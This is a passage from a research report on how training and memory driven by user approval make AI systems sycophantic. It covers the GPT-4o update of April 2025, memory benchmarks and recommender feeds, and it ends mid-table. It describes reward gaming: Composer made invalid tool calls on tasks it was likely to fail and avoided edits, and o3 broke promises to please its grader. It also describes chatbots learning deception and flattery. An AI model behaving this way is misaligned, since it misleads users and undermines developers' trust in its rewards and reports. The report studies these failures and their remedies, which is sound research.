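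These experiments used a small judge model from 2024. A current model would probably catch more harmful responses, especially subtle ones. It would help less with borderline responses unless the developer also set a stricter standard for what counts as harmful.

### How much simulated feedback can show

No real person gave any of this feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the settings were contrived. For example, the booking tool always failed, and harmful decisions led to pleasant experiences. In most settings, Llama also rated the responses of a chatbot built from Llama, so quirks of the model could have affected both the responses and the ratings.

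Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue from the 2% result that if a small minority of real users reward harmful responses, a chatbot could learn to target them, even if everyone else is sensible. They add that people plausibly give such feedback because they like validation, react before the consequences are clear, cannot see everything an agent does, or deliberately encourage bad behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real evaluators on factual and programming questions.

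The reply is convincing on its own point, but the simulation was also unusually easy to learn from because its users followed consistent rules and rated everything. On Meta's chatbot, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. If susceptible users make up 2% of the total and react as often as others, a million messages would yield about 1,000 hearts, including 20 from susceptible users. That is probably too few to learn from, but a billion messages would yield 20,000 from those users. Sparse feedback therefore gives a smaller product some protection, which inferring approval from ordinary replies weakens by supplying labels for many more messages.

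### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-known case involving real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

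Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it appeared to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the favourable test results.

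The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to quickly limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

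The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that the version had stood out in the A/B tests partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about that problem.

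The A/B test could not have shown whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering, because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should earn more of them from test users in either case. Once the update reached everyone, many users recognised the flattery and complained publicly, but an average rating can rise even when a vocal minority hates the change. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

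### Why the cause remains uncertain

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Changes that are harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours a candid business review over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and the thumbs data favour the flattering one by 0.2.

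| Version | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 for candour | Not used | Candour leads by 0.3 |
| Thumbs reward added | 0.3 for candour | 0.2 for flattery | Candour leads by 0.1 |
| Main reward halved | 0.15 for candour | Not used | Candour leads by 0.15 |
| Both changes | 0.15 for candour | 0.2 for flattery | Flattery leads by 0.05 |

If either change were tested alone, candour would still score higher than flattery. The flattery in the last row would have two causes, the thumbs reward and the weaker main reward. To find out what happened with GPT-4o, OpenAI would need to train eight versions, one for each combination of the three changes being present or absent. The company has published no such comparison.

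Some of the problem came before the April changes. The version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, criticising "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how the company trains models, so the April reward added to an existing practice.

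According to the same article, the company concluded in an internal review that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. That makes user feedback the leading suspected cause, though the company made this diagnosis after the event. The incident also involved approval that users gave by clicking a button, rather than approval inferred from their replies.

### What OpenAI changed

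OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This measure could catch advice that users come to regret, but a user who stays happy with bad advice would still count in the model's favour.

OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy, using conversations similar to real ones, and made this score part of the reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests with the fast model, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

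These are large improvements, and the A/B tests covered real traffic. The results also show that a company can reduce sycophancy while still using user data. But OpenAI measured success with the same kind of score it had used in training, so GPT-5 may have improved more on the forms of flattery the score detects than on others.

OpenAI also kept training on user behavior in GPT-5, where a router chose which model answered each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The router wrote no responses, but it could still send more conversations to whichever model users liked better.

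Commercial pressure in the other direction continued. After GPT-5's release, some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, and reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI added the internal tests mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, so they are not evidence that the promises of 2025 prevented another sycophantic release.

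### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Current models do very well on the older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models on several types of question designed to provoke sycophancy, with and without a special reasoning prompt. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model, question type and prompt, no responses were sycophantic, and the highest rate in the other two was 6.7%. The paper concludes that the questions have become too easy to reveal differences between models. Each combination also had only about 30 responses, so a model that gave sycophantic responses 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score.

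Results differ for more personal questions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* tested how ten models replied to people describing conflicts at work and at home. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were in the middle, and the most sycophantic group included Doubao Seed 1.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about work. Anthropic also found that sycophancy varied by topic in real conversations where people asked Claude for guidance. According to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of such conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but the rate was generally lower on other topics.

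How sycophantic a model is also depends on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies to the same personal conflicts from each model's app and from its programming interface. Researchers generally use the programming interface, so the scores they obtain may misrepresent what ordinary users see.

None of these measurements shows how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from user feedback. Yao and colleagues found that even base models, which haven't been trained on anyone's preferences, shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt. To find out, a company would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without user feedback.

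### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor's Composer is closer to the agents this report covers, because its rewards come from what programmers do and write after it responds. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways it learned to game those rewards.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

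Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A clarifying question is often the right response to an unclear request, so no single example would look suspicious. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Cursor argues that gaming is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests because people with work to finish won't put up with it, so every attempt serves as a bug report. That is plausible for broken tool calls, and Cursor also runs automated tests on each new version before release. But Cursor discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring of how often Composer edited code, and flattery might neither give users an obvious reason to complain nor show up clearly in monitoring. A programmer who is told that a poor design is sensible may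 keep the code and thank the agent.

Composer's improved results are also hard to attribute to better code alone. In the A/B test where users sent fewer dissatisfied replies, Composer was also 10.3% faster, and people complain less when responses arrive sooner. Cursor has not reported whether Composer became more likely to agree with its users.

Cursor's earlier experience with code suggestions shows that training on user approval can make a tool less eager to please. Cursor reports that after it trained a new model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. This worked because Cursor could see which suggestions users rejected. The reward penalised unwanted suggestions, so the model learned when not to make one.

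### A chatbot team that stopped optimising user signals directly

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. The predictions looked useful at first because they agreed closely with the team's main reward model and rose over several versions of the chatbot. But the team concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

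Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favoured long answers over questions. Composer had the opposite problem, but both problems arose because some kinds of response received feedback and others didn't. Users also tended to give feedback at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the predictor came to associate pleasantries with approval. The paper compares the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

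The share of positive ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor could score well by recognising the activity without judging the response. And the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If the founder of the meal-delivery business was already in a good mood, almost any review might get a high score.

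These findings show that a signal can favour flattery even if users do not especially like being flattered. If people click at the end of conversations, and conversations end politely, polite phrases will predict clicks. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, people did prefer supportive responses. Comparing only responses from the same point in a conversation might remove the link with polite endings, but not the effect of a real preference for praise.

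After a failed experiment with one version, the team stopped using the predictions as direct rewards. It still uses them, along with other scores, to rank candidate responses when choosing training examples. This reduces the pressure on the chatbot to score well on the predictions but does not remove it, because picking the best of several responses is also a form of optimisation.

### Siding with the grader

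A model might also learn to seek the approval of whatever assigns its rewards, which may not be the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They use the term "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

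A model that acts to satisfy the grader usually behaves the same as one that acts to help its developers, because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a grader that rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. They taught another copy the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

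| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing tasks | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, whichever behavior that was. As training continued, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, on average, across 14 programming tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

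These results are not evidence of sycophancy towards users. The models often sided with the grader against the user, and the tests covered coding and honesty, not whether a model tries to please someone in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and behave differently in another.

The finding still matters for agents that learn from inferred approval, because a classifier grades them based on the user's reply. OpenClaw-RL, for example, instructs its judge to count thanks as a good sign. An agent that had learned to seek high scores from the judge might try to elicit thanks, whether or not the user was pleased. With a more accurate classifier, the scores would match the user's actual approval more closely.

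### How directly each case tests inferred approval

The table ranks these cases by how closely their training signal resembles approval inferred from real users' replies and behaviour.

| Case | Source of the training signal | Users | Evidence about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Software interprets users' replies and actions | Real | Gaming found, but no sycophancy results reported |
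| *CharacterFlywheel* | Models predict continued conversation and thumbs-up | Real | Predictors favoured polite or flattering endings |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Real | Clear increase, but several changes at once |
| Williams and colleagues | A language model rates responses as a user would | Simulated | Controlled evidence of extreme agreement and deception |
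| o3 training run (Højmark and colleagues) | An automated grader scores the output | None | Not tested |

Ranking the cases by how well they show the cause of sycophancy would give a quite different order. The study by Williams and colleagues would come first, because they chose the feedback and could compare the chatbot before and after training. Composer would be near the bottom, because Cursor has not published any measure of sycophancy.

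A more decisive experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same real tasks, one with rewards inferred from users' reactions and one without, and compare how each responds when users are wrong. Cursor already runs A/B tests on real programmers, and it could also measure how often Composer goes along with a faulty design. Independent engineers could judge the designs, and Cursor could report results separately for different kinds of user.

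## How agent memory preserves agreement across conversations

Persistent memory can change an agent's behaviour even while its weights stay fixed. When a user returns, software searches the notes saved from earlier conversations and copies the relevant ones into the prompt. A language model's output depends on its whole prompt, so these notes can change the answer. With a note *m* in the prompt, the agent's response *y* to a request *x* follows *π*(*y* given *x* and *m*) instead of *π*(*y* given *x*).

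Suppose the founder of the meal-delivery business says in March that customers stay for three years, and the agent saves "Customer lifetime: 3 years". When the founder asks for a hiring budget in May, the agent retrieves the note and plans for revenue that the business will probably never earn. The founder did not repeat the claim in May, so nothing in that conversation shows where the number came from. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) contrasts this kind of memory with a search engine, which can offer people information but cannot write it into their memories.

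### Remembering approval and remembering claims

Agreement can persist in memory in two ways. When the founder thanks the agent for a flattering review, the agent can update its record of what the founder likes, which leads to more flattery. The agent can also save the three-year claim itself, even if nothing it wrote pleased the founder.

False claims saved in an agent's notes need a different remedy from an agent's tendency to favour flattery because users respond with thanks. A better approval classifier would not fix the false claims, and a ban on saving unverified claims would not stop the flattery. Most of the research concerns saved claims, which involve no inferred approval.

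### Updating a profile from thanks and complaints

VARS, the system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, updates memory from users' reactions. A small model reads recent messages and turns any preferences into notes, each with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". The system is designed to save too much. In a test, it found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct.

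For each new request, VARS finds up to 64 candidate notes and puts the three with the highest scores in the prompt. The score is

score = relevance to the request + (user profile · note vector).

The profile and the note vector are lists of 256 numbers, and their product is larger when they point in similar directions. The profile starts at zero, so only relevance counts at first.

The user's next message then changes the profile. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" give a reward of -1, while "thanks" or "continue" can give up to +1. If the user has changed the subject, the system shrinks the reward. The update is

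change in profile = *η* × *g* × (*r* - *b*) × (*v*used - *v*expected),

where *r* is the reward and *b* is a running average of that user's rewards. The last bracket is the difference between the average vector of the notes in the prompt and the average the system would expect from its current scores. The learning rate *η* is 0.01 for the long-term profile, and *g* is a guess at how much the notes contributed to the reaction. VARS also keeps a short-term profile, which learns five times as fast but fades during a session and resets at the start of the next.

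Suppose the agent used a relevant note that says "when reviewing plans, be encouraging", and the founder's average reward is 0.2. If the founder says thanks (a reward of 1), *g* is 0.6 and the bracket is multiplied by 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.0048. If the founder complains (a reward of -1), *g* is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.01 × 0.2 × (-1.2), or -0.0024. So it would take about two complaints to undo one thank-you. The designers gave complaints less weight here because, when the notes were relevant, the model itself was more likely to be at fault. If the agent had retrieved no relevant note, complaints would have counted more than thanks.

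In VARS, approval affects which notes the agent uses but not their content, so it can increase flattery only if the notes contain something like "be encouraging". It could also reduce flattery. One simulated user wanted the agent to address fundamental misconceptions directly, and if that user thanked the agent for a blunt correction, the agent would be more likely to use the note recording that preference.

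The researchers tested VARS with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions on maths or programming problems. VARS solved 55.2% of the problems, compared with 54.4% for an agent that wrote itself a summary after each session and 54.3% for an agent without memory. The difference from the summarising agent was not statistically significant. But VARS ran out of turns less often, in 26.4% of sessions compared with 28.8% for the summarising agent, and its users wrote about 7% less.

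The study did not measure sycophancy and left over-personalisation to future work. Because its tasks had checkable answers and its users' preferences were about style, it would have revealed little about flattery. The long-term profile vectors also stayed very small, averaging 0.0033 in length after 60 sessions. If the note vectors have a length of about 1, which is typical, the long-term profile could raise a note's estimated relevance by less than 1%. At these settings, any drift towards flattery across sessions would probably be slow.

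Other designs don't let bare praise change the agent's memory. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), a language model checks whether a reaction contains information about the user's preferences. "Actually, I like Sprite most now" updates the memory, while "Thank you" leaves it unchanged. This would stop polite thanks from reinforcing a flattering review, but a message such as "Be more positive about my numbers" would still get through because it clearly states a preference.

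### What happens after an agent saves a claim

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark, which measures how saved claims affect later answers. Simulated users phrase each of 100 claims in four ways and introduce each phrasing into the conversation in four ways, which makes 1,600 tasks. The researchers ran 16 models in two open-source frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which manage an agent's tools and memory.

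In each task, the user first makes a claim in a five-message chat. The researchers then wipe the chat history but keep the agent's notes, and the user asks three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to handle clutter, and promotes a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. Later, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue every item.

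A judge model gave each answer four scores from 1 to 5, for siding with the claim, using it in its reasoning, treating it as fact and stretching it further. A run failed on a measure if any of its three answers scored at least 3. The main result, the average of the four failure rates, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. Without a saved note, the model had no access to the claim, so the lower rate measures how often the questions alone led it to the user's position.

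The agents decided whether to save a claim, so the 32.5-point difference is not purely the effect of the note. An agent that agrees with a claim is more likely to save it, and also more likely to agree when the subject comes up again. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the difference to 28.4 points, and comparing runs with the same model and framework reduces it to 25.3. The judge could also see the saved notes when it scored the answers, which may have made it more likely to notice a claim's influence. The direction of the result is still convincing, because agents agreed with the claim more often after saving it in all 32 combinations of model and framework.

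### Notes that are firmer than the original claim

Agents often recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. In 38.8% of runs, the saved record presented it as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure to follow. In 25.0%, the record didn't show that the claim came from the user. If the founder says "I'd guess people stay about three years" and the agent saves "Customer lifetime: 3 years", the next model to read the note can't tell that the figure was a guess.

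The way users phrased a claim strongly affected whether agents saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of the claims that users presented as notes they had written, but only 23% of those presented as opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims presented as procedures and 7% of those presented as opinions. Repeating a claim hardly changed how often agents saved it.

The agent framework mattered about as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed in 37.5% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 76.2% in OpenClaw. Testing a model on its own could therefore predict poorly how sycophantic an agent built from it will be.

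Newer models failed much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. Across four model families, the latest generation challenged the claim more often and saved it less often than the previous one. The latest models failed in 40.8% of runs when they saved the claim and 16.8% when they did not, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for the previous generation.

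Mao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is moving into memory, because saving a claim multiplies the failure rate by 2.4 in newer models, up from 1.6 in older ones. However, the gap in failure rate between saved and unsaved claims shrank from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points. If a newer model saves a fifth of the claims it receives, saved claims would account for at most about five points of its overall failure rate.

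### Retracting, editing and preventing notes

Mao and colleagues tested four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The first three act after the agent has saved the claim. The table shows failure rates for later questions on the same subject as the claim.

| Remedy, applied over two messages | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
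| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| An instruction tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Taking the claim back helped least, probably because the old note often stayed unchanged. Asking for an edit worked better, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. Some of these may have been corrected versions, since the benchmark detects a claim partly by matching words.

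The fourth remedy was to warn the agent before it could save anything. In Hermes-Agent, a strong warning reduced the share of claims saved from 22.8% to 14.2% and the failure rate across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3%. The results in OpenClaw were similar, and a milder warning had less effect. With the strong warning, agents failed about as often as in runs where they saved nothing.

This experiment is better evidence that notes cause failures, because the researchers changed the agent's behaviour. But the failure rate fell by 6 percentage points, more than fewer notes alone would explain. The share of claims saved fell by 8.6 points, so even if each avoided note had lowered the chance of failure by 32.5 points, the failure rate would have fallen by only 2.8 points. Among the notes the agent still saved, the share that overstated the claim also fell, from 34.1% to 23.5%.

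### What memory extraction leaves out

In many products, separate software, not the agent, chooses what to store. It extracts short statements from each conversation and retrieves them later. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with a benchmark called MIST. The benchmark pairs questions about science, medicine and morality with generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception or a dubious moral principle. The model then answered the question with either the whole conversation or the extracted memories in its prompt.

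They defined sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any context but changed to the user's wrong answer with it. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

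Memory appears to preserve agreement mainly because the extraction software keeps what the user said and drops the assistant's objections. When the assistant criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user accepted the criticism during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Retraction worked so much better in MIST than in the study by Mao and colleagues because the user changed their mind before the software extracted anything, so the memory could include the change.

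In a separate comparison, presenting a conversation in the prompt as memories, rather than with minimal formatting, raised sycophancy on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%. Models apparently give more weight to text described as a memory. This extra weight also helps when the user's stated view is correct. In those cases, the model corrected 86.7% of its wrong answers to moral questions when given memories from Mem0.

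The moral results may overstate the problem. An agent can read a note that a user holds a certain principle as a request to apply it, so some of the changed answers may be attempts at personalisation. The science and medicine results don't have this ambiguity, and they showed increases of only a few points.

Bensal and colleagues also tried three fixes for Mem0, which had a sycophancy rate of 41.0% on moral questions in this experiment. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%. Including the assistant's messages in the extraction reduced it to 20.3%, though the software often recorded the assistant's objections as the user's own views. Replacing the extracted statements with a summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8% and slightly improved recall on a separate test. The summaries were about as short as the memories, so brevity did not cause the sycophancy.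 But this method had no way to reconcile old summaries with new ones, which would matter over months of use.

### Profiles of real users

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 American students, who talked to a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, and counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models received either no context, a student's whole conversation history, or a short profile extracted from that history.

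The profiles raised sycophancy far more than the full histories did in three models. The estimated increases were 45 percentage points versus 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 versus 2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 16 versus 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the histories raised sycophancy by 25 points and the profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

The profiles, unlike the histories, came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may have caused much of the difference. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated conversations written by a chatbot raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long prompt of any kind can apparently make some models less critical.

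When the researchers asked for explanations of political issues, however, conversation history brought the explanations closer to the students' views only if the model could infer those views accurately. An agent can therefore become more agreeable about personal conflicts without learning anything useful about the user, but it has to infer the user's politics correctly to slant an explanation towards them.

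### Memories that are true but should not count

Even an accurate memory can mislead an agent. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ignore a memory when they should. For example, an agent comparing laptops should not choose the user's favourite over one with better specifications. Other tasks check whether an agent applies a preference outside its proper context, follows a preference the user has since changed, or makes good use of one that is still valid.

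On factual questions, memory made both tested models more sycophantic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's mistaken belief in 18.7% of cases without memory, 32.7% with the whole conversation, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven memory systems. When a preference conflicted with evidence, the whole conversation could produce more sycophancy than extracted memories. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, followed the preference in 99.3% of cases with the whole conversation and 69.0% with Mem0.

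For three of the memory systems, more than 60% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant information. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash follow evidence over preferences, especially when it had the whole conversation. But the instruction reduced its accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the preference. Telling an agent to treat every note as unverified would probably also reduce accuracy on such tasks, but Mao and colleagues did not measure this.

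*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied over-personalisation more broadly. It reports that memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, but this isn't a measure of sycophancy. More than half of the 1,700 test cases check for repetitive answers, and about a quarter check whether the agent brings up personal details for no reason, such as mentioning a user's love of hiking in an answer about tax.

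The separate scores for sycophancy also got worse. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements fell from 81.0 out of 100 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Its score for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas fell from 83.4 to between 43.4 and 51.0. The models in this study are fairly old, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest that current ones would do better.

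### Why the studies disagree

The studies stored different things and used different tests, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the agent remembered | Compared with | What counted as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* | Style preferences, ranked partly by users' reactions | Other memory methods, or none | Not measured |
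| Mao and colleagues | Claims the agent chose to save | Runs in which it did not save the claim | Later answers rely on the claim |
| Bensal and colleagues | Statements extracted by software | The whole conversation | A correct answer changes to the user's wrong one |
| Jain and colleagues | Profiles of real students | No context | No suggestion that the user was at fault |
| Xiang and colleagues | Beliefs and preferences from simulated conversations | No memory, or the whole conversation | Memory outweighs facts, context or evidence |
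| Hu and colleagues | Details from long conversations | No memory | The agent endorses errors or automatically takes the user's side |

The results conflict most on giving the model the whole conversation, which did almost no harm with GPT-5.2 in MIST but badly hurt Qwen3-8B in *MemSyco-Bench*. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model, and the conversations in MIST could include the assistant's objections. In *MemSyco-Bench*, the evidence was somewhere in a long conversation, and a short list of memories may have made it easier for a small model to find. Whether extraction helps or hurts therefore depends on whether it keeps the evidence against the user's view. SuperMemory, one of the systems that Xiang and colleagues tested, usually failed to retrieve the evidence, and Qwen3-8B did no better with SuperMemory than with the whole conversation.

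### How widely a reaction should apply

When the founder replies "Stop picking at the numbers", the agent has to decide whether the request applies to one draft, to every review for this founder, or to everything the founder asks. If a developer trains on the reply, it also affects other founders.

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user called Kate says that she likes Coke, so the agent brings her one when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea at those times. The agent had saved a preference that was true but too broad. They prove that, under simplified conditions, an agent that updates its memory after each such correction makes only about one mistake per change in preference, while an agent that never learns from corrections keeps making mistakes. The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right action. This is reasonable for drinks, since Kate decides what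 she wants, but the founder's corrections can be wrong because the founder doesn't decide how long customers stay.

Software can also widen a preference by accident. VARS treats a preference as universal if its condition has fewer than three words and no specialised terms. A note with the condition "giving feedback" and the action "be encouraging" would probably qualify, and would then go into every prompt for that user. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect with saved claims. When later questions were about a different subject, agents relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs if they had saved it and 17.8% if they had not.

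By default, an agent should apply a user's reaction narrowly. A founder's reaction to one review is good evidence about that review but weaker evidence about what the founder will want next month. An agent could use the reaction in the current conversation and save it only if the founder reacts the same way several times. Even then, it should save preferences about tone separately from claims about the business, because the founder may repeat a claim that is false.

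Storing a user's reactions only in that user's memory keeps them from affecting other users, and the user can read and delete the notes, which they couldn't do with model weights. But it also makes problems harder to detect, because a company that tests its agent with empty memory would not see that the agent has become more flattering towards one founder, and that founder may have no reason to complain. Training on many users' reactions averages out some individual quirks, but Williams and colleagues found that a shared model could still learn to treat susceptible users differently. Memory can supply the information needed to recognise those users.

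### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows that approval-driven memory updates, by themselves, make agents more sycophantic over time. VARS updates memory in response to approval but does not measure sycophancy. The other studies measure sycophancy, but the memories they used did not depend on whether the user was pleased. OpenAI's GPT-4o update changed how the model used memory along with several other things, so it can't settle the question either.

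VARS would make the experiment fairly simple. Researchers could give three copies of an agent the same notes and users. The first would update its profile normally, the second would never update it, and the third would receive the same rewards in random order. Every few sessions, each agent would review business plans with known flaws, using a temporary copy of its memory so that the test did not affect later sessions. If only the first agent became more flattering, approval would be the likely cause. If the first and third changed equally, the updating process would be the more likely cause.

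## What recommender systems show about optimising engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that each person sees, learned from users' reactions long before chatbots did. Most social media feeds optimise engagement, which is behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Three things can go wrong. People may engage with posts that they wouldn't say they want. The system gets data mainly on posts it has chosen to show. And a system that maximises engagement over a long period can score higher by changing what people want. These problems have different causes, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

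### From predicted reactions to a ranking

For each post that a user might see, the recommender predicts the probability of several reactions. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = *w*like × P(like) + *w*reply × P(reply) + ...

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. A post insulting the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.30, or 0.32. The insulting post ranks higher, although the user is much less likely to like it, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one.

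In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its formula for ranking posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X has since adopted a model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The platform still ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

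Companies rank feeds by engagement because it keeps people coming back. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stayed with a platform longer and spent more time on it than users with chronological feeds.

### How Twitter users judged their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want what this kind of ranking shows them. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

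The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
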